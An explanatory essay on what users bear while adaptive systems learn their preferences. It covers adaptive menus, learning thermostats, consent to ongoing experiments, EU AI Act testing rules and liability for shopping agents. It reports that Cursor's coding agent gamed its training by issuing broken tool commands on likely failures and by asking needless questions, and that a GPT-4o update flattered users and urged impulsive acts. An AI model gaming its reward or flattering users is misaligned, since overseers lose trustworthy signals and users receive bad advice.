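Where a doctor can judge whether a decision is sound, the doctor can take on some of the early burden that would otherwise fall on patients. Utah is letting software from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions for the next 400 patients afterwards, then check a weekly sample.

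For the first 100 patients, the physicians pay for the software's mistakes with their time, as long as they notice them. This works best against frequent mistakes. If the software made a serious one in 1 percent of cases, the chance that none would occur among the first 100 patients is

0.99^100 = 0.37.

The chance that none would occur among 500 patients is below 1 percent, so physicians would very probably see such a mistake by then. But 400 of those patients would already have their prescription when the physician reviewed it. Physicians may also start approving out of habit, as many of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done with their coding agent. Only the patient can find out whether they can bear to use a cream every night, even if a physician has judged it medically suitable.

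## What has been found with adaptive interfaces?

An adaptive interface is software that changes its layout, suggestions or behaviour according to how someone uses it. A wrong guess usually delays the user by only a second or two, so researchers can cause hundreds of errors and time them, which nobody could do with a brain stimulator. But people use these interfaces all day, and in a product such as a chatbot some errors are much more serious.

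### Why better guesses can slow the user down

People soon learn where a menu command is and stop searching for it. If software moves commands to save people time, some of that knowledge becomes useless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selecting a command in its familiar place takes 1.5 seconds. The software adds a small toolbar with copies of the commands it expects the user to need next. Finding the command there takes 0.9 seconds. If it isn't there, the user has wasted 0.5 seconds looking and then goes to the familiar place, for a total of 2.0. If the toolbar has the right command with probability p, the average time is

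0.9p + 2.0(1 − p) = 2.0 − 1.1p.

At p = 0.5 this is 1.45 seconds, slightly faster than having no toolbar.

Now suppose a new version guesses right 58 percent of the time, but moves commands instead of copying them. The rest of the menu shifts, so finding any other command takes 0.4 seconds longer. The average becomes

0.9p + 2.4(1 − p) = 1.53 seconds.

The guesses have improved, but the user is now slower than with a menu that never changes.

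### Experiments with menus and toolbars

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested three menus, each with a section at the top for four commands. With each menu, 27 students made 200 selections modelled on an office worker's use of Microsoft Word, then repeated them. The fixed menu had the four most frequent commands at the top. Software could change the adaptive menu after every selection, based on recent and frequent use. Participants could set up the adaptable menu themselves between the two rounds.

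| Menu | Time for the second 200 selections | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 307 seconds | 4 |
| Set by the user | 319 seconds | 15 |
| Changed by software | 332 seconds | 8 |

The adaptive menu was about 8 percent slower than the fixed one. The comparison put the adaptive menu at a disadvantage, because both menus started with the best four commands for the whole sequence, which designers wouldn't normally know in advance.

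Setting up a menu took an average of 142 seconds. Participants were 92 seconds faster in the second round with the menu they had set up, but practice alone made them 21 seconds faster with the fixed menu. Customising therefore saved about 71 seconds per 200 selections, so users would recover the setup time after about 400 selections, or roughly eight weeks of the office worker's use. Five participants either didn't customise their menus or didn't seem to understand how. Four of them had used the customisable menu first, before seeing how much a short list of frequent commands could help.

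Adaptive interfaces work better when they copy commands than when they move them. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006), 26 people edited documents with several versions of Word's toolbars. Most satisfaction ratings favoured an extra toolbar that held copies of buttons and left the originals in place. In a faster test with eight expert users, this toolbar performed significantly better than the ordinary interface. Moving buttons gave a less certain improvement, even though it should have saved more clicks.

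The pace of change seems to matter too. Gajos and colleagues point out that menus like those of Findlater and McGrenere had done well in an earlier experiment, where they changed only once per session. *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989) tested 63 people on menus that kept re-sorting themselves to put the most frequently used items first. According to Gajos and colleagues, people were slower with these menus and found them disorienting. But constant rearrangement helped in a 1985 experiment with a telephone directory of over a thousand entries, perhaps because nobody could have memorised the original order.

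A second toolbar experiment varied accuracy and predictability separately. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008), 23 people clicked buttons as the computer named them. The extra toolbar contained the right button either 50 or 70 percent of the time. In the predictable version it showed the eight most recently used buttons, and in the other its contents changed at random.

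Raising accuracy from 50 to 70 percent cut the average time from 197 to 177 seconds. Predictability made almost no difference to speed, but it raised people's sense of control from 3.7 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Many participants assumed that even the random changes had a purpose and that the software was trying to help.

Errors also made people more likely to ignore good suggestions. When the button they needed was on the toolbar, participants used it 86 percent of the time in the more accurate version and 71 percent in the less accurate one. A system that explores a lot early on may therefore lead users to stop checking its suggestions, and so lose the feedback it was exploring to get. These sessions lasted less than an hour, though, so they can't show whether people would start checking again once the suggestions improved.

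### How much exploration people tolerate in recommendations

Recommendations are easier to experiment with because users can skip a bad one. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked over 600 people to choose a film from a made-up streaming service that recommended five at a time. Depending on the group, from zero to all five of the recommendations were exploratory. Microsoft explains that the researchers chose these films at random to measure the worst harm that exploration could do.

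People did not rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent when one or two of the five films were random. When more were random, the ratings dropped sharply and people interacted much less with the recommendations, which gave the system less to learn from.

This means a service can reduce the burden of exploration on the user by spreading it out. To show someone 20 unfamiliar films, it could fill four lists or use one place in each of 20 lists. The second plan takes longer but should annoy the user much less, and probably produces more useful clicks.

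The study covered one choice in one session. A random film in every list might irritate users over months, and Facebook's *Explore-Exploit* (2018) acknowledges that constant exploration can worsen the user's experience. The finding also doesn't apply to exoskeletons or brain stimulators, because users can't skip a bad setting.

New users may tolerate less exploration than established ones. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) report in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* that more exploration stops helping people with short histories sooner than it does people with long ones. If so, a system can experiment less with new users, even though it most needs to learn about them.

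The evidence for this is weak, however. Ayiku and colleagues used old logs of film ratings and music listening, and had four standard recommendation programs generate lists that no user saw. They measured usefulness in two ways: whether a list included the item the person chose next, and whether the person kept using the service. An unfamiliar song can fail the first measure because it is hard to predict, particularly for someone with a short history, even if that person would have loved it. They also relied on differences in exploration that arose between lists, rather than varying it deliberately.

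### Keyboards that learn from corrections

A typing system can learn from corrections that the user would make anyway. In *X2T*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 12 people type by looking at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam filmed their eyes. The software treats each backspace as a sign that it picked the wrong word. It starts with the probability that an ordinary eye-tracking program gives each word and multiplies it by the estimated chance that the user will keep that word.

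Suppose the eye-tracking program gives one word a probability of 0.6 and its neighbour 0.4. The software estimates from earlier backspaces that the user would keep the first word with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.18 and 0.36, so the software now picks the second word two-thirds of the time.

X2T was more accurate than the eye-tracking program alone for 10 of the 12 people. The eye-tracking program got worse during the session, probably because people moved their heads or the light changed. X2T stayed about as accurate as it was at the start, which accounted for much of its advantage.

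The users apparently adapted too, changing how they looked at the screen to suit X2T. When Gao and colleagues ran X2T on recordings of the same people using the ordinary program, it did worse than it had live. An update to such a system could therefore make some of the user's practice useless.

One person also tried X2T with a brain implant. It chose correctly in 60.7 percent of 300 attempts, compared with 46.3 percent for an older program run on the same signals. X2T made about 43 fewer mistakes, but that still leaves about 118 for the user to correct. Users also need a reliable way to signal a mistake, such as a button or a device they sip or puff on.

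Other users can't always do part of this work. In a simulation with recorded handwriting, Gao and colleagues trained the software on one writer and tested it on another. Across four randomly chosen writers, it correctly recognized at most about 6 percent of another person's characters.

### Thermostats that mistake a visit for a habit

A wrong temperature affects everyone in the house, including people who had no part in setting it. The Nest thermostat, released in 2011, takes about a week to build a schedule from the changes people make, then keeps revising it. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) draws on interviews with 23 people from 19 households and on three-week diaries kept by one person in each of ten households.

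Most users liked the thermostat, largely because it was easy to control, but they found its learning less useful than they had expected. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The thermostat treated this as a daily preference. He had been happy with it six months earlier but was now thinking of removing it.

People turn the dial the same way whether they want a change for one evening or for good. If the thermostat waits for them to repeat a change, it will treat fewer temporary changes as permanent, but people with a new routine will have to keep correcting it for longer. Yang and Newman suggest letting users mark a change as an exception, which takes a little effort each time. Their participants were mostly well off and keen on technology, and 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men. Less enthusiastic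 users might well have tolerated fewer mistakes.

Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes trials before the launch in which its thermostat saved energy by choosing temperatures that users had never set. Users were unhappy with the results. When the thermostat started with a ready-made schedule, users overcorrected and ended up with schedules that wasted more energy than if it had started with none. The company therefore had the thermostat start with a blank schedule and use only temperatures that the user had chosen.

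The 2014 version also treats an untouched dial as a sign of satisfaction, which can be a mistake. One woman in Yang and Newman's study used to wear a sweatshirt indoors in summer because her previous thermostat was too confusing to adjust, so software that learned from her inaction would have kept her cold.

Nest Labs tested the new version by telling everyone in a six-week trial that they were getting it, then giving half of them the old one. People with the new version adjusted the temperature 8 percent less often. In a survey afterwards, 46 percent of respondents with the new version preferred it to the old one. Of those who had been given the old version again, 36 percent also preferred the "new" one, which suggests that much of the apparent preference came from being told it was new.

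### Coding assistants trained on their users

Some AI products now learn from their users within hours. The code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next change, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company retrains the model behind these suggestions on what users accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

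They give a simplified version of the scoring. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent when p is below 25 percent. This is the rule for acting or waiting from Horvitz's work, without the option of asking.

The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. This is good evidence that learning from users can reduce their burden, at least when each mistake is easy to dismiss.

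Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious faults. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.3 percent more often and users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

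They also disclose two things the agent learned that nobody wanted:

- The training process discarded any attempt in which the agent gave an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to give broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score.
- The agent lost points for bad edits but not for edits it never made. It learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky ones, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply.

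The second error leads an agent to ask needless questions, which would have been easy to mistake for politeness. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they don't, while a question earns 0. An agent with a 40 percent chance of success would earn −0.2 on average by editing, so it asks, even if the instructions are clear and the answer won't help. The Minecraft assistant that learned to build almost nothing had been trained with a similar flaw.

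Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the scoring. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the agent works for real users, who want the job done and will object. But this means users discover the fault by suffering from it. The researchers don't report how many people received the faulty versions or how much time they lost. Some of those people may not have known they were helping to train the agent, which raises a question of consent.

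### When users approve of the wrong thing

Users are unlikely to object to a mistake they like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

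OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Testing on a small group of users didn't catch the problem, because those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

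Asking more users the same question would probably have made things worse. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. A thumbs-up for bad advice could equally come from a user who wants flattery or from one who wants good advice and hasn't noticed that the advice is bad. Telling the two apart requires evidence other than approval, such as an expert's judgement or how the user feels about the advice a month later.

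OpenAI says it will now let such concerns block a release even when the metrics look good, and it may offer early versions to volunteers. Volunteers would bear more of the early errors, but they could still fail to notice the flattery as an error if they enjoyed it too. The company's account doesn't include an estimate of how many people followed bad advice during those days. Those people may have been harmed far more than anyone who had to reject a line of code.

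### When the trials change what the user wants

All the methods so far try to measure a preference, but comparing options can also change it. Ou, Mayer and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) that people may change their aim partway through a series of comparisons, while the software assumes that the aim stays fixed. Someone adjusting a photograph might choose brighter versions until it is bright enough, then choose versions with natural colours. The software would treat the later answers as noise and could settle on a picture that meets neither aim.

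Ou and colleagues tested six ways of asking people their preferences, with 360 participants. They recommend having users rank several options at once and show how far apart the options are, because this gets more information from each round. The method suits pictures and text, but exoskeleton wearers have trouble remembering more than two settings.

A more lasting change can occur when people get used to what they are given. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour creates new preferences. Suppose a user values layout A at 0.7 and layout B at 0.5, and the system wrongly gives them B 50 times. They get used to B and come to value it at 0.8, while A stays at 0.7. By their original preferences they have lost 50 × 0.2 = 10, but by their new ones B was the right choice and they have gained 50 × 0.1 = 5.

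Regret can't determine which preferences to use. Franklin and colleagues propose also considering what people want their preferences to be and how they want them to form. A typist who has got used to a faster layout would probably be glad of the change, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot's praise might not be, especially if they learned how it happened. Considering these wishes is a better test than current satisfaction, but it is hard to apply because a system could influence the wishes too.

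Thermostats show how hard it is to measure whether an adaptive interface's changes bother people. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that shifts a household's temperature schedule over several weeks until it uses 5 to 10 percent less heating and cooling on average. If people don't change the schedule back, they may have been just as comfortable all along, have got used to it, or be uncomfortable without knowing why. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports that, in a field trial by two American electricity utilities, some people raised their temperature settings after getting a Nest and others lowered them.

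To get a cleaner measure for its 2014 simulations, Nest Labs used records from people who had turned off schedule learning soon after installing the thermostat. Their temperature changes couldn't be reactions to a learned schedule. But people who turn the feature off early may want different things from those who leave it on and have to live with the schedule it learns.

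## Can users give meaningful consent to a system that learns on them?

Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid risky edits while working for programmers, some of whom may not have known that they were helping to train it. Asking them first would have been fairer, but it is hard to say what they would have been agreeing to. To make an informed choice, a user needs to know:

- that the system is still learning, and for about how long
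- what it may try
- the worst result it could plausibly cause
- who will benefit from what it learns
- how to stop it.

Most of this fits in a short notice. One for a muscle stimulator might read: "In your first month, about one use in 20 will test a setting you have not tried. The current will stay between 1 and 4 milliamperes. A test may hurt for a few seconds. The results will also help us set up other people's devices. Pressing the side button returns the device to your usual setting."

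The maker can guarantee the range of currents by building in a fixed limit. It can't be as sure how much pain they will cause, because nobody has tried those settings on this user. SafeOpt's theorem, for example, limits how often a search breaches the comfort threshold but not how severe a breach could be. The user can agree to a range of currents and a way to stop, but has to accept the risk of the worst result without fully knowing how bad it could be.

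The operator of a steering scheme like that of Kremer and colleagues could still tell users who benefits, because it has to hide only earlier users' results and can disclose the rule it follows. Users could therefore agree to the rule in advance, though not to each trial.

### Why one agreement at sign-up is not enough

Someone who signs up agrees to the system as it is that day. Cursor can release a new version of its agent every five hours, so a single agreement could cover about 1,750 versions a year. In online preference inference, even the designers can't list the trials beforehand, because the software selects each one partly based on answers the user hasn't yet given.

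Genetic testing raises a similar problem. A person's genetic code hardly changes, but scientists keep revising what parts of it mean. Horton and Lucassen (2019), in *Genomic testing in healthcare*, point out that patients and doctors can agree on what to look for but can't specify in advance what they might find.

The risks can also change after a user consents. Yada, Samawi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding how the informed consent process influences the decision to participate*, cite a warning in Canada's research ethics policy about trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing best. Such trials may favour treatments whose side effects take longer to appear. An exoskeleton that learns from preferences users give after 20 seconds could likewise come to favour settings that cause sore joints a week later. A user who consented on the first day could not have known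 this would happen.

### Consent to each activity, or notice and oversight?

Hospitals have debated this at length because of learning health systems, which study their own routine care and use the results to change it. *Learning health care systems* (Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several kinds. If staff only analyse patients' records, the main added risk is to privacy. If an algorithm recommends treatments and keeps revising its advice as results come in, patients also face physical risks because the advice may be wrong. This second kind closely resembles the systems in the earlier sections.

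On one view, patients should consent to each learning activity, as they normally would in research. People arguably have a right to decide whether anyone does research on them, however small the risk. Random assignment also replaces a doctor's judgement about the individual patient, and ethicists disagree about whether that adds risk.

The other position accepts notice and oversight when the risk is low. Horton and Lucassen report that the ethicists Nancy Kass and Ruth Faden argue that research ethics has relied too heavily on consent to respect patients. Kass and Faden would also require hospitals to involve patients in decisions about learning, be open about it, and answer for whether the results improve care. Wouters and colleagues add that the line between research and care protects people inconsistently. For example, a patient treated by a trainee may face real risk without any of the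 safeguards of research, while a study no riskier than ordinary care may need full ethical review.

American rules let a review board waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done otherwise and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, among other conditions. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* (O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should normally tell people about a study even when consent is waived. Surveys find that many people want to know when they are in a study. People who find out later may assume the researchers had something to hide.

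Some trials that had a waiver of consent still told patients about the research. One tested whether kidney patients did better with dialysis sessions of at least 4.25 hours. The researchers gave each eligible patient a written explanation and put up posters with a number to call to ask questions or opt out. In another trial, patients received letters about the study so that its text messages wouldn't confuse them.

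A review board judges the risk to patients in general, so it may miss a particular patient's reason to worry. Notice also gives that patient a chance to speak up, which matters for preference learning. But people may change their behaviour once they know about a study, those who opt out may come mostly from certain groups, and many people never read posters.

There is a strong case for relying on notice and oversight instead of individual consent where both exist. A hospital has a review board that can reject a study, but a company that makes thermostats or coding tools usually decides for itself whether its experiments are harmless. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* observes that social media users in such experiments don't give consent and rarely know about them. Companies that defend their experiments as low-risk often provide neither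 notice nor independent oversight.

### Who agrees when a hospital asks

The university hospital in Utrecht set up a learning system for patients with possible heart and blood vessel disease. It asked them for written consent to use their records in research and to store blood samples, so the added risk was mainly to privacy. Zondag, Groenhof and colleagues (2023) found in *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias* that 41.5 percent of the 5,730 patients invited agreed, 33.3 percent declined and 25.2 percent never replied.

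The patients who agreed weren't typical. About 66 percent of patients in vascular medicine agreed, compared with 27 percent in geriatrics. Those who declined tended to have less education and were more likely to have already had cardiovascular disease.

This can lead a system to the wrong conclusion. Geriatric patients made up 31 percent of those invited but only 20 percent of those who agreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of geriatric patients and 35 percent of the others prefer a gentle setting. Among everyone invited, the share who prefer it is

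0.31 × 0.90 + 0.69 × 0.35 = 0.52,

but among those who agreed it is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.46.

A system that chose its default by majority would therefore pick the stronger setting, against the wishes of most patients.

An opt-out rule would have fixed little of this, because most of the distortion came from people who said no. If the hospital had included everyone who didn't decline, it would have kept about 67 percent of patients instead of 41.5 percent. But geriatric patients would still have made up only 23 percent of them, and the gentle setting would still have lost, with about 48 percent. Zondag and colleagues suggest that frailty and difficulty understanding consent forms may explain some refusals. If so, clearer explanations would help more than an opt-out rule.

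Patients who didn't agree also had less complete records:

| Information the researchers could extract | Agreed | Declined | Never replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 94% | 88% | 48% |
| Smoking status | 96% | 67% | 26% |
| Ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke | 71% | 41% | 2% |

Zondag and colleagues worry that this leads to worse care. The evidence is weak, because smoking status came from a questionnaire that the hospital posted with the invitation. Someone who ignored the invitation probably ignored the questionnaire too. They also didn't test whether the missing patients would have changed any medical finding.

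### Explaining odds that change

Yada and colleagues looked for research on how people decide whether to join an adaptive platform trial. These long-running trials test several treatments, add or drop some along the way, and often change patients' odds of getting each one as results arrive. Only four of the 1,085 articles the team found met their criteria.

In one of the four studies, people considered a hypothetical stroke trial. Enrolment was 12.8 percent higher when the odds of being assigned to the better treatment would rise during the trial, but significantly fewer people could correctly say how the trial would assign patients.

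Patients disagreed about whether consent forms should mention that the odds of getting each treatment change during a trial. Advisers to a real stroke trial left this off the form because explaining it would take time in an emergency and might make the trial sound too promising. In another study, patients and carers wanted the form to say that people who join later have a better chance of getting a better treatment.

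That statement is accurate, but the first participants will learn from it that they have the worst odds. Anyone whose condition can wait then has a reason to let others go first. Early users of a shared learning system are in the same position, so an operator that is honest with them may have to pay them to take part.

There is also no agreement on when to tell people about changes. Researchers can describe every possible change at the start or ask again when one becomes relevant. Draft guidance from the American drug regulator favours describing all the treatments a participant could receive. That is feasible with four drugs but hard with the 1,750 gaits available to the exoskeleton software of Li and colleagues. A user can more easily understand the limits of the range, especially after trying a few settings near them.

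### Do people object to experiments as such?

In 2014, Facebook researchers reported that they had hidden some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Users' own posts shifted slightly towards the mood of what they saw. In their paper, they treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy at sign-up as informed consent. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments* describes a huge backlash, after which several companies stopped working with academics on experiments.

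People may have objected to the gloomier feed, to the lack of consent or to the experiment itself. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the last objection in 16 studies with 5,873 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one study, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Some participants read that the director put the steps on doctors' badges, some read that they went on posters, and others read that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, people rated the badges 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7.

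Across four of the studies, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent made that complaint when they read about a director or doctor imposing one option on everyone, also without asking for consent. Meyer and colleagues consider this inconsistent, because an untested policy also carries risk, and nobody learns from it.

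*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation, which is that people may object to an experiment because they dislike one of its options. Suppose 30 percent of guests can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut one would each be bad for 30 percent of them, but choosing between the two at random could harm 60 percent. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the scenarios, the experiments scored about the same as the worse of the two policies (3.48 against 3.44). They had to estimate this by pairing ratings from different people. In six studies of their own, reported in *Critical Condition*, people accepted corporate experiments whenever they accepted every policy being tested, even if the experiment involved deception and no consent.

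To test this, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, which the dessert argument can't explain. The exception was a scenario about self-driving cars. While 44 percent of people ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37 percent ranked it best.

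Whether a study finds an aversion to experiments depends on its details. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies, most with slightly changed wording, that included people from several Western countries. Only the exact repeat of an earlier study found the aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the longer descriptions in the new studies may have made participants less attentive.

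Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people during the COVID-19 pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated the experiment below both of the options it compared. Objections were weakest for COVID drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody yet knew which was best. Vogt and colleagues also cite separate work in which stating that participants had consented reduced objections but didn't remove them.

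Some people will probably object to an experiment whatever it compares, but nobody knows how many would object to a particular product. The participants in these studies were all judging imaginary decisions, mostly about other people. The scenarios also compared two options that each seemed acceptable, whereas a learning device may try dozens of settings, some of them unpleasant, which makes an objection easier to justify.

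Designers can still use the critics' argument as a test by asking whether users would accept a setting if everyone received it. Hiding cheerful posts from all of Facebook's users would probably fail. For options that pass, Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking whether they would help find out.

### People whom the user's consent doesn't cover

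When a device's owner agrees to let it experiment, the owner's guests, passengers and neighbours haven't agreed to anything. A pedestrian can't read a notice from every self-driving car that passes. Researchers have sometimes run similar experiments without asking the people affected. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces such experiments on voters back to at least the 1920s, when a researcher in Chicago randomly chose which districts would receive information about registering to vote. However, receiving an unwanted leaflet is far less dangerous than being near a car that is still learning.

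Bystanders usually gain little from what a device learns about its owner, so there is a good case that its experiments should add almost no risk for them. An exoskeleton could try new gaits only when nobody else is within reach, and a thermostat could stop experimenting when guests are present.

Carers can speak for themselves, and operators should ask them separately when trials will add to their work. O'Rourke and colleagues describe a trial in which emergency doctors were among the people studied. The trial's researchers told the doctors about the new prescribing software by email, at staff meetings and on posters, and gave them a number to call to opt out.

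When a person can't consent, someone else has to decide for them, often quickly in intensive care. Relatives guess patients' wishes wrongly about a third of the time. Leaving such people out protects them from bad trials, but the system then learns nothing about what suits them, as with Utrecht's geriatric patients. A reasonable compromise would allow a trial only if the person is likely to benefit, the effects are reversible and someone independent of the operator has approved it. Any sign of refusal should end the trial, even from someone who could never have signed a consent form, such as a man with dementia who turns his head away from a feeding robot's spoon.

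### Real-world testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires informed consent for some experiments on users. Articles 60 and 61 apply to companies testing certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and access to essential services.

Companies must tell participants the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and can have their personal data deleted. The company needs approval from a national authority. A test can last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Law enforcement bodies can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test doesn't harm the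 people involved.

These rules cover much of what a user needs to know, but they stop applying when the product goes on sale. After that, a system that keeps trying settings on its customers doesn't need their consent under these two articles, though other laws, such as data protection law, may apply. Thermostats and adaptive menus generally don't count as high-risk. Medical devices have their own rules for clinical studies, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the AI Act's testing provisions to them and to other regulated products.

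### Controls that keep working after sign-up

A user who can limit exploration doesn't have to foresee every trial. The rule of Wu and colleagues already has a suitable control, α, which sets the share of the default's results that the system may put at risk. At first, untested options can't exceed that share of uses, so a maker could describe an α of 5% to users as "at most one test in 20 uses".

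It could also show what caution costs. In the earlier example, an option that works 80 percent of the time needed about 13 trials before the software could count on any success from it:

| User's limit | α | Uses needed for 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One test in 50 uses | 0.02 | 650 |
| One test in 20 uses | 0.05 | 260 |
| One test in 5 uses | 0.20 | 65 |

Horton and Lucassen propose something similar for genetic testing, where patients could indicate how open they are to research. Limiting the number of trials a system runs doesn't restrict how bad each one may be, so users also need a limit on the range of settings it can try. Frail people may well choose the strictest limits, and the system would then learn least about those who most need a good fit. Users could instead choose every trial themselves, as the exoskeleton wearers with the thumbstick did, but that takes more effort.

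A non-learning mode is simpler. It should let users stop the tests while the system keeps learning from their ordinary corrections, since many people will mind only the tests. A hearing aid could stop trying new settings but still remember that its owner turns the volume down in restaurants. With the tests off, the device should also keep the best setting it has found so far, because users aren't really free to refuse if refusing leaves them with a poor factory setting.

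Undo can reverse a change to a menu, but not a painful shock or a decision a user made on a flattering chatbot's advice. Users should also be able to undo what the system has learned. One man turned his thermostat back up after a visit from his pregnant daughter, who disliked the heat, but it still had the schedule it had learned during her stay. A button to make it forget the past week would have solved his problem.

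Finally, the system can ask for consent again, but should do so rarely. Anthropic's paid testers grew less careful as they received more requests, so asking with every update would soon be useless. The system should instead ask when something the user relied on when they agreed is about to change. The stimulator could try 3.2 milliamperes without asking, because the user has accepted anything from 1 to 4, but it should ask before going to 5, or before the maker starts using the results for a new purpose. Consent could also expire after a month or two. If the user ignored the request to renew it, the tests would stop and the stimulator would stay at its present setting.

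## Who is liable when a learning system gets a user's wishes wrong?

In late 2026, users often pay for the mistakes a system makes while learning their preferences, even though agreeing to let it learn doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to pay. The user usually bears the loss if a mistake only wastes money, but the manufacturer may have to pay if it injures the user. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that AI has no legal personhood in the United States, so responsibility has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal party.

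### A shopping agent buys the wrong chair

Suppose an American asks a shopping agent for a comfortable desk chair for up to $400. The agent has inferred from past orders that this user cares mostly about looks, so it buys a stylish $380 chair in a no-returns clearance sale. The chair arrives on time and undamaged, but the user finds it too hard to sit on.

The sale is probably binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for someone even if nobody reviews what it does.

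Disputing the payment probably won't work either. *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists the errors that a credit card holder can dispute. One is a charge by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Here the agent had actual authority, because the user told it to spend up to $400 on a chair. If it had spent $500, the seller could still claim that it had apparent authority, meaning that the user's conduct gave the seller good reason to believe the agent could buy. State law decides such questions. It developed around human agents, so it is hard to predict how courts will apply it to software.

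Cardholders can also dispute a charge if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. The rule covers a wrong item, a wrong quantity or a late delivery. But the seller delivered the chair the agent ordered, and the rule excludes complaints about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted.

A debit card gives less protection. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets someone else use their card is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. The comment refers to people such as relatives and co-workers, and nobody knows yet whether it extends to software. Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others have already warned that users may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*.

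### What the provider, the seller and the card company offer

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for purchases that its agents make for them. Users must also give the agent suitable guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, cap the company's total liability at $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, even if they proved that OpenAI was liable for the whole $380.

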